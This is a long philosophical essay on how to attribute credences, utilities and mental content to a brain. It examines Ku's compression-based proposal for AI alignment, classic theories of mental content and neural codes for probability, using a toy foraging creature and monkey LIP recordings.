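The reversed attribution, on which the creature hates finding food and thinks most cues point the wrong way, is our usual algorithm with the names of the hypotheses "food on the left" and "food on the right" swapped and the actions unchanged. Ku's first stage identifies an algorithm whose states don't yet stand for anything, so the two count as one candidate at that stage and can be distinguished only by what their states are about.

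The main difficulty is the last row, which is the earlier reading on which each cue indicates a move by the prey, but with a long line of burrows instead of five. Digging left catches the prey if it is at least two burrows to the left, and digging right works the same way. A creature that starts out certain where the prey is stays certain, and it digs exactly when the counter does. This algorithm doesn't need Bayes' rule or a reliability for the cues, and it works with any utilities that rank catching the prey above leaving and leaving above failing.

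Ku's criteria therefore seem to favour an algorithm whose credences are all 0 or 1. They favour it more strongly for the capped counter, because an algorithm with five burrows updates perfectly and one with buried food doesn't. Ku might not mind this result, because she thinks the simplest intentional systems refer only to their own sensory states. In that case, the creature would just be certain of its own tally of cues.

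### What compression can and can't settle

Suppose the causal model records the cell's voltage to a tenth of a millivolt. Counts from −10 to 10 then cover 2,100 possible voltages, and a table listing the effect of each kind of cue at each voltage has 4,200 entries. A decision algorithm replaces nearly all of this table with a few rules and a short formula that turns voltages into credences.

We presumably have to include the formula when we measure the length, because the algorithm doesn't describe voltages without it. This would exclude Putnam's rock, because the only way to pair the rock's states with the counter's is to list every pair, and that list is as long as a record of what the rock did.

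But "a left cue adds 10 millivolts" is shorter than any decision algorithm for the counter. Ku excludes it because she considers only candidates with the form of a decision algorithm. Her definition will therefore assign the counter some decision algorithm, however little it explains, unless we also require a minimum score, and the summary doesn't include one. Ku meant her definition for adult human brains, whose physical description leaves far more to compress.

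Compression can also favour one reading over another on poor grounds. If the counter took its cues to be right two thirds of the time, each left cue would double the odds. A utility of −3 for a failed dig would then give the right behaviour, since 3 lies between 2 and 4. Compression might favour this reading over our usual one because the numbers 2 and 3 take less space to write than 4 and 6, which has nothing to do with how reliable the cues are.

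The proposal does better with a creature that has more varied choices. For example, a counter might see how many thorns it will get if it digs in the wrong place. At a count of 1 it digs if there are fewer than 4 thorns, at 2 if there are fewer than 16, and at 3 if there are fewer than 64. Each further left cue quadruples the number of thorns the counter will risk. If every thorn is equally bad, its odds must quadruple too, so it takes the cues to be 80% reliable.

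To attribute a reliability of 0.9 instead, we would have to say that 4 thorns have a disutility of 9, 16 thorns 81 and 64 thorns 729. A program for this curve is longer than one for a straight line, so compression favours 0.8. The moving-prey algorithm also loses most of its advantage, because its utilities would have to include the same quadrupling. On Ku's definition, the creature's utilities are whatever the best-scoring algorithm assigns. If that is the straight-line algorithm, there is no further fact that could make it true that the creature really minds later thorns more than earlier ones.

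Ku measures length by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces something, which no program can compute in every case. To be sure that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one, and we have no general way to tell whether those still running will ever stop. One commenter thought that assumptions like Ku's make the approach unworkable in practice, but that it could still serve as a model of the ideal. In reply to a similar worry, Ku said that Kolmogorov complexity was the only uncomputable part she knew of and that a finite approximation could replace it. She expected the rest to be computable, though its complexity might be "super-duper exponentially exponential".

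Uncomputability isn't a serious objection to a definition, because a shortest program exists whether or not we can find it. Approximation is riskier, because when two candidates differ by only a few bits, a small error could reverse their order. The choice of programming language is a problem even for the exact definition, since a program that is shorter in one language may be longer in another. Changing the language can change lengths only by a limited amount, so it matters little when one candidate is far shorter, but it can reverse the order of candidates as close as our two readings of the counter.

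### Ambition and higher-order utilities

Without ambition as a criterion, an algorithm could score highly while explaining very little. In the creature whose digging and walking depend on separate cells with conflicting credences, an algorithm that covers only the digging is perfectly coherent. Ambition favours one that also covers the walking, but that algorithm has to include the conflict and so is less coherent. We need weights to tell which algorithm scores higher. The same trade-off will come up often in a human brain, which also controls breathing, blinking and much else that may not involve decisions.

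Ku's criterion of instrumental rationality covers *higher-order utilities* as well as ordinary ones. She explains that these concern decisions about what to value or how to decide, rather than what to do. For example, a gambler may want to place a bet and also want to stop valuing betting. The mapping needs higher-order utilities because some changes in a brain are changes in its utilities, and the algorithm has to produce those too.

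The counter has no higher-order utilities, since its thresholds never move. Suppose another creature starts out like the counter but raises its threshold from 2 to 3 after a run of failed digs. There are at least two ways to explain this:

- **It learned something.** It now takes its cues to be 70% reliable. The odds are about 5.4 to 1 at a count of 2 and 12.7 to 1 at a count of 3, so with a utility of −6 for a failed dig, it should wait for 3.
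- **It changed what it values.** It still takes its cues to be 80% reliable, but the utility of a failed dig has gone from −6 to −30. The odds at a count of 2 are only 16 to 1, so it should again wait for 3.

The learning explanation needs only extra credences about reliability, which the failures change. The other explanation must either add a higher-order utility that favours caring more about failure or leave the change unexplained. Ku's criteria therefore seem to favour the learning explanation, unless we need higher-order utilities anyway to explain the creature's other behaviour.

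Ku later uses higher-order utilities to work out what a person would value after better decisions of this kind, setting aside unrelated distortions. A commenter asked how she could identify a distortion, since a bias in one person may be a taste in another. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order criteria. This test is clear once we know the criteria. But if two candidate algorithms tie, the same change may be a decision about what to value under one and noise under the other. Ku can't then use the distinction to break the tie, because it depends on which algorithm we choose.

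A reader asked how Ku's method for combining people's utilities would choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Her utility functions only ranked outcomes, and she agreed that they would probably have to rank lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. The counter shows why a mapping also needs utilities that rank lotteries. A creature that digs at a count of 1 and one that waits for 2 could both rank food above leaving and leaving above a failed dig, so ranking outcomes alone doesn't distinguish them.

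### Better for whom?

Commenting on the 2021 talk, a reader named Steiner suggested treating preferences as part of our model of a person, inferred from all sorts of data, rather than as something to read from the brain. Ku replied that a practical system could rely on such data and on approximations, but she thought it would still need an accurate concept of what it was approximating. She also said that physical states count as beliefs and desires when they play the right role, and that these beliefs and desires are real. She specifies that role by combining Chalmers's account of implementation with Dennett's intentional stance.

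Steiner then asked what makes an explanation in terms of beliefs better, and for whom. A perfect predictor who knew all the physics of a brain could say which button a person would press without needing to mention beliefs or wants, and could also predict microscopic details that no psychologist could.

Ku's criteria give part of an answer. Whether an algorithm's credences obey the laws of probability doesn't depend on who evaluates it, and neither does its length once we have chosen a programming language. The perfect predictor could calculate every score even if it had no use for the result. The pattern exists whether or not the predictor needs it, as in Dennett's stockbroker example.

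Physics couldn't give the predictor a reason to think that a high score on these criteria amounts to having beliefs. Ku sees much of philosophy as conceptual analysis, which turns unclear questions into well-defined empirical or mathematical ones. She could therefore say that her criteria spell out what people mean by belief and desire, much as Lewis said of his principles. Steiner's proposal is nearly the same: he wanted to tell the predictor to model people by their own standards for attributing beliefs and desires.

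The weights are harder to justify in this way. People's ordinary concept of belief may include some preference for coherent and simple attributions, but it's unlikely to specify how much weight each should get. Ku regards her work as a framework in which others can replace the components they disagree with. But changing the weights will change the credences and utilities assigned to some brains, even though nothing in those brains has changed. A realist would have to say which set of weights is correct, or accept that those brains' attitudes are partly indeterminate.

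## What makes a credence be about one thing rather than another?

Even if we know that some state plays the role of a 0.8 credence, we may not know what it is a credence *in*. Steiner raised a version of this problem in his exchange with Ku, using a thermostat in which a metal spring opens or closes a switch as the temperature changes. He argued that we can't say what the thermostat's goal is until we know whether the switch runs a heater or an air conditioner. Suppose the switch closes when the room is cold. The device then keeps the room near a set temperature if it runs a heater, but makes a cold room colder if it runs an air conditioner, even though the spring and switch are the same.

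The counter has the same problem. Suppose its cues are whiffs of a smell that buried food gives off. At a count of 1, its cell could carry a credence of 0.8 in any of these claims:

- The food is on the left.
- The source of the smell is on the left.
- In the long run, most of the whiffs will come from the left.

A left cue is four times as likely if any one of these three propositions is true as if it is false, so all three get the same credence at every count. Nothing inside the creature's head favours one over the others.

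The choice can still affect whether the creature is rational. Suppose its credence is about the source of the smell, its utilities are about food, and it thinks one source in ten is inedible. At a count of 2, its credence that there is food on the left is then 0.94 × 0.9, or about 0.85. This is just below the break-even credence of 0.86, so the creature shouldn't dig. To explain why it digs, we need to know what its credences and utilities are about as well as how large they are. A state's *mental content* is what it is about, or what it represents as being so.

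### Causes and information

Causal theories begin with the idea that a state is about whatever causes it, but the simplest version leaves no room for mistakes. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. On that version, her "cat" state is about cats or crumpled paper, so she hasn't made a mistake. This is the *disjunction problem*. Similarly, misleading whiffs sometimes raise the counter's count when the food is on the right, so the count would be about food on the left or misleading whiffs.

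Fred Dretske based his answer on information. By his definition, a state *indicates* a condition if the condition has probability 1 given the state and suitable background conditions. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it can be wrong because things don't always perform their functions. But no count makes it certain that the food is on the left. In Dretske's strict sense, the count indicates only how many more left cues than right cues have arrived. His theory is therefore hard to apply to credences, since a system needs them mainly when its evidence is inconclusive.

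Dretske used some ocean bacteria to illustrate another problem. They contain tiny magnets that guide them down to sediment without oxygen, where they can survive. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. We could say that their magnets misrepresent where the safe sediment is, or that they correctly represent the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske suggested that a creature represents the more distant condition only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, so that no fixed list of nearer causes could be what it represents instead. The counter can't learn, so its states would fail this test. Barry Loewer objected that every creature stops learning when it dies, so there is still a fixed list of nearer causes that it could be representing.

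Jerry Fodor proposed instead that some causal connections depend on others. A fox in poor light can make someone think "dog", but only because dogs make her think "dog". Dogs would still have this effect if foxes didn't. The state is about dogs because its other connections depend on the one with dogs, and not the other way round.

For the counter, this test seems to pick out the smell. Stray whiffs would still raise the count if food became odourless, but food would no longer raise it if the cell stopped responding to whiffs. The connection with food therefore depends on the connection with the smell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes this as a general difficulty for Fodor, because we perceive every distant object through something nearer. It adds that using several senses may only replace this problem with another. If the counter could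 also hear beetles gnawing at the food, the connection with food would survive the loss of either sense, and there might be no single connection on which all the others depend.

### What the count is for

A column of mercury responds to both temperature and air pressure, so we can use it as a thermometer or as a pressure gauge. Its function determines which of these it measures. *Teleological* theories, also known as teleosemantics, use biological functions to determine mental content in a similar way. A heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping sound, because pumping helped our ancestors survive and so explains why we have hearts.

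Ruth Millikan argues that a representation's content depends on how it is used by part of the creature, which she calls the representation's consumer. The content is the condition that had to hold for this use to help the creature's ancestors. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, but this helped its ancestors only when those things were food, so for Millikan the frog's visual state represents frog food. Digging left likewise helped the counter's ancestors only when food was there, so a count of 2 represents food on the left.

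Karen Neander objects that evolution can't have selected the frog's eyes for responding to nutrition, because they can't detect whether something is nutritious. She concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving. She can still deny that it represents the pattern of light on the frog's retina, because the visual system responds to that pattern as a means of responding to the object. On her view, the counter would represent a buried thing with a certain smell. If someone buries a scented stone on the left, a state that represents something on the left misrepresents the stone as food on Millikan's theory but is accurate on Neander's.

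Millikan's answer can be hard to accept, as Paul Pietroski's example of the imaginary kimu shows. A mutation makes some kimu enjoy the sight of red, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. By chance, this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state represents an area free of snorf, because only avoiding snorf helped their ancestors. But if we planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly approach it. Millikan accepts this result, but it means that the desires her theory assigns to the kimu are a poor guide to what they will do.

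Credences raise a further difficulty for Millikan's theory. At a count of 1 the counter leaves, and it gets nothing by leaving, whether the food is on the left or the right, so we can't find a condition that had to hold for its ancestors to benefit. Even at a count of 2, a credence of 0.94 isn't mistaken just because the food is on the right, since this should happen about one time in 17. We could extend the theory by pairing each count with how often the food was on the left when the creature's ancestors reached that count. The frequencies would be 80% at a count of 1 and 94% at a count of 2, and they help explain why natural selection favoured digging at 2.

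This extension would favour a reliability of 0.8 over one of 0.9, so a theory of content would do more than determine what the credence is about. But it would also mean that a species could never inherit credences that were wrong about the conditions in which it evolved. It seems possible for a whole species to be overconfident and to compensate with too much fear of failure.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, also bases content on functions, but these functions can come from learning or from helping an organism to persist, as well as from natural selection. A system's task is an outcome it produces reliably in varied conditions and that one of these processes has stabilised. Its states get their content from relations to the world, such as correlations, that help explain how it performs the task. These correlations needn't be perfect. The counter's count correlates with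 both the smell and the food, but the correlation with food more directly explains why its digs succeed.

This seems a good account of the counter. But Shea sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states as harder cases, so we can't assume it also works for a person's credences. Shea also points out that researchers can agree about what an organism responds to and how it behaves but disagree about what it represents. For example, they disagree about whether infants represent other people's beliefs or only track their behaviour. Frances Egan is more pessimistic, saying in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* that no existing informational or teleological theory picks out content as precise as we usually assume mental representations have.

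### Roles and interpretations

Another survey, *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, contrasts theories based on regular causal connections with *functional role semantics*, also known as conceptual role semantics. In functional role semantics, a state's content depends on the role it plays. For example, a state might mean "and" because someone in it tends to infer each of the two claims it joins.

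If we include only roles inside the head, this approach doesn't distinguish the counter from a creature with the same cell wired to detect predators. The approach works better for a creature with many connected beliefs, because fewer subjects would fit the whole pattern. We could also include the cell's links to its surroundings, but then we would again have to choose among food, the smell and the whiffs.

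Interpretationists such as Davidson and Dennett assign content to all of a creature's states together. On this view, we attribute beliefs about food to the counter because they make sense of its digging. Beliefs about the smell would also make sense of the digging if we attributed a desire to dig up smelly things, so we need a principle for choosing between them. Lewis would reject sufficiently unnatural contents, but that wouldn't rule out beliefs about a smell. His principle of charity favours food, because it is more intelligible for a hungry creature to want food than to want to dig up smelly things.

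### Building the world from sense data

In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku begins with sense data, which need no outside connection to have content because they refer to their own occurrence. Ku builds all other content from them using logical and causal structure. For example, a whiff state means something like "this whiff is occurring", and a more complex state might mean "the cause of these whiffs is on the left".

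In her reply about the thermostat, Ku said that whether a system refers to external things depends on how it reasons. Its reasoning must be such that content like "the cause of these sensory states" explains its brain and behaviour better than content about the sensory states alone. One sign would be that its reasoning conforms to Pearl's rules for causal models.

Imagine a creature that can release the smell of food from a gland. It raises its count after most whiffs on the left, but not after those it released itself. This is good causal reasoning, because an effect you produce yourself is not evidence of its usual cause. One such habit isn't strong evidence that the count is a belief about food, since the short rule "ignore whiffs from the gland" would also explain it. But if the creature also ignores gnawing sounds that it makes itself, combines whiffs with other sounds, and stops counting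 when it sees the food, a belief about one hidden cause could replace several separate rules.

The counter does none of this, so on Ku's account its states are probably only about its own cues. Such states can't misrepresent anything outside the creature, so a scented stone wouldn't make them false. The stone would make the more sophisticated creature's belief false if it believed that the cause of the whiffs is also what tastes good.

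Ku calls her view neo-descriptivist because it holds that a state refers to whatever fits a description built up in this way. A familiar difficulty for such views is that people often seem to think about things they would describe wrongly. Suppose the whiffs come from a fungus that grows beside the food. If the creature's description is "the cause of these whiffs, which tastes good", nothing fits it. We might still say that the creature has beliefs about the food it digs up and eats every day.

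### A replica made by lightning

*On Swampkinds* (Millikan 2014) quotes Davidson's 1987 thought experiment, in which lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into a physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation. But Davidson says "it can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place", and doesn't see how it can have thoughts.

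Suppose lightning assembles a counter with its cell at 210 millivolts. If a left cue arrives and then the bell rings, it will dig left like any other counter. On a teleological theory based on evolution, its cell has no function and so no content, although it matches an ordinary counter's cell exactly. Shea allows functions to come from learning and from an organism's persistence, so the counter could presumably acquire functions as its digging kept it alive.

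Fodor's theory seems to give the replica content straight away, because it depends on the causal connections that hold at a particular time, not on how they arose. On Ku's account, the replica also has all the original's descriptions, because they come from the structure of its reasoning. But a description such as "the person I married" would no longer fit Davidson's wife when the replica uses it.

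Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts. Dretske tried to weaken this intuition by imagining a storm in a junkyard that produces an exact copy of his old car, except that its fuel gauge doesn't move with the amount of fuel. We can't call the gauge broken, because nobody designed it to measure anything. Millikan and Neander reply instead that the nature of thought may not be obvious to us, just as people once didn't know that water is H₂O. A liquid could look exactly like water without being water, and Swampman's states could likewise seem to be thoughts without being thoughts.

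These replies show that intuition alone can't refute the teleological theories. But if we accept a theory on which the new counter has no credences, we lose an explanation that works equally well for both creatures. Each leaves at a count of 1 and digs at 2 because it updates a credence and compares expected utilities. The new creature does lack a history that would explain why it is so well suited to finding food.

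### Narrow and wide content

Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Suppose a woman on Earth has a twin there who is physically just like her, ignoring the water in their bodies. Her "water" thoughts are about H₂O, and her twin's are about XYZ.

*Wide content* depends partly on things outside the head, such as the thinker's surroundings or history. *Narrow content* is what physically identical thinkers must share. Suppose the counter's food is a tuber, and its twin lives on an island where a different plant has bulbs with the same smell and food value. At a count of 1, the counter has a credence of 0.8 about tubers, and its twin has a credence of 0.8 about bulbs. Their credences differ in wide content, but both creatures dig after the same cues.

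For Millikan, the twins' states might both be about nourishing food, or one might be about tubers and the other about bulbs, depending on how precisely we describe what helped their ancestors. Fodor's theory has trouble with things that a creature can't tell apart. Anything that stopped tubers from affecting the cell would also stop bulbs from affecting it, so neither connection is more basic than the other, and the state seems to be about neither tubers nor bulbs.

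Ku can give the twins the same narrow content by using *intensions*, which are roughly functions from possible worlds to what a term refers to in each. For a creature that can think about hidden causes, "the cause of these whiffs" has a single intension that picks out tubers in one place and bulbs in the other.

Narrow content seems to be enough to predict what the counter will do, because two creatures with the same credences, utilities and narrow contents will make the same choices given the same cues. Wide content helps explain why those choices succeed. Someone trying to give the creature what it wants also needs wide content, because she has to know what to bury.

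### Seven biscuits

Content may also have to distinguish between two ways of thinking about the same fact. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, a child has counted the biscuits in a jar but hasn't learned about squares. She might have credence 0.95 that there are seven biscuits and only 0.5 that the number of biscuits squared is 49, although the two claims are true in exactly the same possible situations.

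McGregor and colleagues' attributions don't capture this difference, because in attributing a belief they claim only that a system's behaviour fits it, not that the system thinks about the fact in any particular way. The child might take a bet on seven biscuits immediately but hesitate over a bet on 49. McGregor and colleagues expect that explaining patterns of delay and error would require a good deal of extra mathematics.

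The causal and teleological theories also have trouble distinguishing the belief that the jar contains seven biscuits from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits in it is 49, because no condition in the jar could make one true without the other. Fodor raised a similar objection with "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which he took to apply to the same animals. That case is easier, because hearts and kidneys have different effects and natural selection can respond to one rather than the other. Ku's intensions also distinguish the two descriptions, since there could be a creature with a heart and no kidneys. But the two biscuit beliefs have the same intension, because they are true in all the same possible situations.

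The best answer is probably that only one of the beliefs has the idea of squaring as a part. Teleological theorists can give this answer if they allow complex representations to get their content from simpler ones. Ku can give it too, because her first stage is meant to identify the syntax of mental content, meaning how its parts fit together. We could look for physical evidence by altering the part of the child's brain that deals with squares and checking whether only the belief that contains the idea of squaring changes.

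Her syntax also affects how coherent she is. If both beliefs are about the number of biscuits, and one is about the square of that number, the laws of probability require her to have the same credence in both, so credences of 0.95 and 0.5 are incoherent. We could interpret her as coherent by treating the two beliefs as unrelated, but we would then have trouble explaining why a short arithmetic lesson brings her credences together.

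### Which comes first, content or credence?

The causal and teleological theories mostly assign content to states that we have already picked out. We can therefore use them once we have found the decision states, but not to determine whether a state is a credence or a utility. David Papineau's teleological theory requires that distinction from the start. For him, a desire's content is the result that evolution or learning selected it to produce, and a belief's content is the condition under which acting on the belief would satisfy the desire. We can't apply this theory to the counter until we have decided what to treat as its desire for food.

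Interpretationists need content earlier, since charity rules out the reversed attribution for making the creature hate *food*. Without that content, the reversed attribution is just our usual algorithm with different labels. On Shagrir's view of computation, we need some content even to say which algorithm the brain is running.

Conceptual role theories can find the decision states and some of their content together, because both depend on how the states interact. Ku instead tries to find the decision states first, using only their structure. This handles the reversed attribution surprisingly well if the creature can think about hidden causes. The creature's algorithm has a hypothesis that makes left whiffs likely, and gives digging left a utility of 1 if the hypothesis is true and −6 if it is false. In the creature's surroundings, food on the left makes left whiffs likely, so the hypothesis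 refers to food on the left. We can therefore conclude that the creature wants to find food without assuming that wanting food is reasonable.

This doesn't help us choose between reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, since both readings are about the same food. It also uses facts about the creature's surroundings. On Ku's account, then, knowing everything about a brain would be enough to find its decision states, but not to find everything those states refer to. Interpretationists who rely on wide content need facts about the brain's surroundings or history even to find the decision states.

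## Which brain events could count as assigning a probability?

In the counter, one cell's voltage rises by a fixed step with every left cue, so it's easy to say which physical state would carry a credence. Real neurons are less regular. They communicate mostly by brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron in the cortex may fire eight spikes when an animal sees an object and five when it sees the same object again. Neuroscientists have proposed several *neural codes*, which are rules linking such activity to probabilities. Depending on the code, a credence of 0.8 belongs to a group of cells at one moment, to their activity over a period of time, or to the connections that produce that activity.

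### Spikes that jointly fix a credence

In *Bayesian inference with probabilistic population codes* (2006), Ma, Beck and colleagues argued that neurons with variable responses are well suited to encoding probabilities. In a *probabilistic population code*, the spike counts of a group of neurons together determine a probability distribution.

Suppose neuron A fires 8 spikes on average when food is on the left and 2 when it is on the right, and neuron B does the reverse. Both follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model of random counts, on which a neuron with an average of *f* spikes fires exactly *r* of them with probability

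*e*^(−*f*) *f*^*r* / *r*!

On one occasion A fires 3 spikes and B fires 2. If the neurons vary independently, this pair of counts has a probability of about 0.0077 when the food is on the left and 0.0019 when it is on the right. Both probabilities are small because any exact pair of counts is unlikely, but only their ratio, which is 4, matters. If the two sides were equally likely beforehand, the credence in "left" should be 0.8.

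Each spike from A multiplies the odds by 8/2 = 4, and each spike from B divides them by 4. The odds depend on A's spikes minus B's, by the same formula we used for left cues minus right cues. Neither neuron's spike count determines the credence alone. If A fires 3 spikes, the credence is 0.8 when B fires 2 and 0.06 when B fires 5.

Total activity matters too. Counts of 6 and 4 are in the same proportion as 3 and 2, but they give odds of 16 to 1. Ma and colleagues show how this works for quantities with many possible values, such as the direction of a sound. Each neuron responds most to its own preferred direction, so the group's activity forms a hill that peaks near the most likely direction. The hill's height is inversely proportional to the variance of the distribution, a measure of how widely it spreads, so a taller hill means more certainty.

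This makes some Bayesian calculations easy. Suppose an animal sees a bush shaking 10 degrees to its right and hears rustling from 16 degrees. The variance is 1 for sight and 2 for hearing. The best combined estimate gives sight twice as much weight as hearing, which puts the source at 12 degrees with a variance of 2/3. In suitable units, the hills for sight and hearing have heights of 1 and 1/2. If a third group of neurons adds the spikes from the other two, its hill has a height of 3/2, which is the right height for a variance of 2/3.

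Addition works only if the two groups respond to the world in matching ways. If the hearing versions of A and B averaged 9 and 3 spikes instead of 8 and 2, each hearing spike would multiply the odds by 3 instead of 4, so a cell that combined the groups should give it about 79% of the weight of a seeing spike. Ma and colleagues proved that weighted sums like this remain optimal for a broad class of neurons in which the variance of the spike count grows in proportion to its average. Cortical neurons seem roughly to fit this description. They also simulated a network of more realistic neurons, and it combined two cues almost optimally.

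### Credences spread over time

Patrik Hoyer and Aapo Hyvärinen suggested another kind of code in the early 2000s, and József Fiser and colleagues developed it in 2010. In a *sampling code*, the activity at any moment represents one definite possibility, such as "the food is on the left". The network's credence in a possibility is the fraction of time its activity represents that possibility. If a network spends 80% of its time in "left" states and 20% in "right" states, it has a credence of 0.8 in "left". No single event counts as assigning this credence, because a network with a credence of 0.3 in "left" is also sometimes in a "left" state.

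Icard's *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* describes how a creature could act on such a code. It draws some number of samples, adds up each option's utility across the sampled situations, and picks the option with the largest total. Suppose the counter follows this rule, with its usual utilities of 1 for finding food, 0 for leaving and −6 for a failed dig. With five samples, it digs left only if all five are "left", since four successes and one failure add up to −2, which is worse than leaving. The table shows how often it would dig left.

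| Samples | At a count of 1 (credence 0.8) | At a count of 2 (credence 0.94) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 94% |
| 5 | 33% | 74% |
| 100 | 8% | Over 99.9% |
| Exact calculation | Never | Always |

With one sample, the creature never leaves, because any single sample makes one of the digs look certain to succeed. As the number of samples grows, its choices approach those of an expected-utility maximiser.

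If a creature draws only five samples and all of them are "left", then 100% of its samples are "left", but it seems wrong to say that it was certain. Icard avoids this problem by identifying the credence with a *propensity*, meaning how strongly the system tends to produce each kind of sample, whether or not it produces many. A roulette wheel likewise has a 1 in 38 chance of landing on 7 even if nobody spins it. On this view, the credence is a property of the network's connections together with its current input. To assign credences to such a brain, an implementation function would have to include whatever sets the tendency to spike, not just the spikes.

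Icard illustrates the idea with a small artificial network that represents rooms. Its five units stand for a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink, and each unit switches on or off at random with a probability that depends on the others. A unit with combined input *x* switches on with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), so an input of 1.39 gives 0.8. When we hold "window" and "lamp" on and let the network run, "chair" is on 81% of the time, compared with 24% when we hold "stove" and "sink" on. Ten connection strengths determine the probabilities of all 32 possible rooms and 80 conditional probabilities of this kind.

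A sampling network helps answer an objection by the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who doubted that a mind could store all the probabilities it would need to update on any evidence. With 40 possible furnishings, there are over a trillion kinds of room. The network needn't store a probability for each kind, because the probabilities are implicit in how it behaves.

Some evidence for sampling comes from vision. If an experimenter shows a different image to each eye, people usually see one image for a while and then the other. Icard reports that a sampling model by Samuel Gershman and colleagues predicts how the times between switches vary, and several other features of this rivalry. *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* (Orbán, Berkes and colleagues, 2016) develops a sampling theory of the visual cortex in which neurons' responses vary more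 when uncertainty is greater. *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics* (Festa, Aschner and colleagues, 2021) reports that sampling-based inference, tuned to the statistics of natural images, could account for the variability recorded in the primary visual cortex of macaques.

In a *distributed distributional code*, each neuron's firing rate instead represents the average value of some function of the hidden quantity. If one neuron's rate represents the average distance to a prey animal as 3 metres and another's represents the average *squared* distance as 13 square metres, the variance is 13 − 3² = 4 square metres. Neurons that represent the averages of other functions can specify more of the distribution's shape.

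These codes make different predictions. In the simplest population code, uncertainty lowers the hill of activity, while in Orbán and colleagues' theory it makes activity more variable. *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* proposes another candidate, fluctuations in how strongly neurons respond overall, and describes the question as still open. But few experiments test the codes against one another. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (2024) points out that it's often unclear whether the evidence for one code rules out the others, and that some codes once treated as rivals are closely related.

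### Decoding a probability and using one

Ma and colleagues say that neural activity "automatically encodes" probability distributions. If a neuron's response varies with the state of the world, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible state given the response. But the same calculation works for anything that varies with the state of the world. We imagined a patch on the counter's skin that glows as the count rises but doesn't affect digging. An observer could calculate from the glow that the food is on the left with probability 0.8, but nobody would conclude that the glow is the creature's credence.

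Lange, Shivkumar and colleagues, in *Bayesian Encoding and Decoding as Distinct Perspectives on Neural Coding*, trace some of the disagreement about neural codes to an unstated difference over what the probabilities are probabilities of. In *Bayesian decoding*, the brain uses its sensory activity to infer a feature of the world that the experimenter has defined, such as the angle of a line on a screen. In *Bayesian encoding*, neural activity represents probabilities for the hidden quantities in the brain's own internal model. These quantities might be small patches of edge and texture, none of which corresponds to the experimenter's angle. The same spikes could then be both samples of edges in the brain's model and, from the experimenter's point of view, a population code for angles.

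People who agree on what a credence is about can still disagree about its value. Suppose neurons A and B average 8 and 2 spikes in still air but 6 and 4 on windy days. An experimenter who has recorded on windy days calculates that each extra spike from A multiplies the odds by 1.5, so she decodes counts of 3 and 2 as a credence of 0.6. But the cells that trigger digging may respond to A's lead of one spike in the same way in any weather. If so, it seems better to attribute the still-air credence of 0.8 and say that the creature is overconfident when it's windy. This also allows the creature's model of its surroundings to be wrong, which wasn't possible when the credence was read directly from the environment.

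There is evidence that human brains make mistakes of this kind. *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference* reports that people treat their own hearing as more precise than it is. *A New Perceptual Bias Reveals Suboptimal Population Decoding of Sensory Responses* models a visual system whose later stages decode earlier responses using wrong assumptions about their noise. An ideal decoder attached to the ear or the eye would give the credences such people should have instead of the ones they actually have.

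Brain activity counts as a credence only if later circuits use it in a way that suits a probability. It is not enough that an experimenter can decode a probability from it. Icard similarly holds that subjective probabilities should capture how likely things look to the agent, respond in some way to evidence, and combine with utilities to guide choice.

We can test the last condition by changing a utility. If a failed dig had a utility of −2 instead of −6, the break-even credence would fall from 6/7 to 2/3, and a creature with credence 0.8 should start to dig. The activity that carries the credence should stay the same when the choice changes, whereas activity that merely prepared the creature to dig would change too. The original counter fails this test because its thresholds never move. We can say that it acts as though it had a credence of 0.8, but its cell uses the number in only one way.

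### Monkeys adding up evidence

Yang and Shadlen (2007), in *Probabilistic reasoning by neurons*, came close to finding a cell like the counter's in a real animal. They trained two monkeys to look at four shapes, shown one after another from a set of ten, and then move their eyes to a red or a green target for a possible drink. Each shape had a fixed weight, and the four weights added up to the logarithm (to base 10) of the odds that the red target would be rewarded. Eight of the ten shapes had weights of ±0.3, ±0.5, ±0.7 and ±0.9. Each of the other two made one colour certain to be rewarded, unless both appeared together.

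Suppose a monkey saw shapes with weights of 0.9, 0.5, −0.3 and −0.5, which add up to 0.6. The odds on red were then 10^0.6, or about 4 to 1, so choosing red would be rewarded with a probability of 0.8. In these units, called *bans*, each left cue is worth about 0.6 to the counter.

There were 715 possible combinations of shapes, too many for the monkeys to memorise easily. After months of training, one monkey chose the better target more than 85% of the time and the other about 75%. Yang and Shadlen recorded from 64 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region involved in planning eye movements. Each neuron responded when the monkey planned to look at a particular part of the visual field, which contained one of the targets. As each shape appeared, the neurons' average firing rate rose or fell in proportion to the evidence that choosing this target would bring a reward. After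 the second, third and fourth shapes, the rate changed by about 2.5 spikes per second for every ban of evidence.

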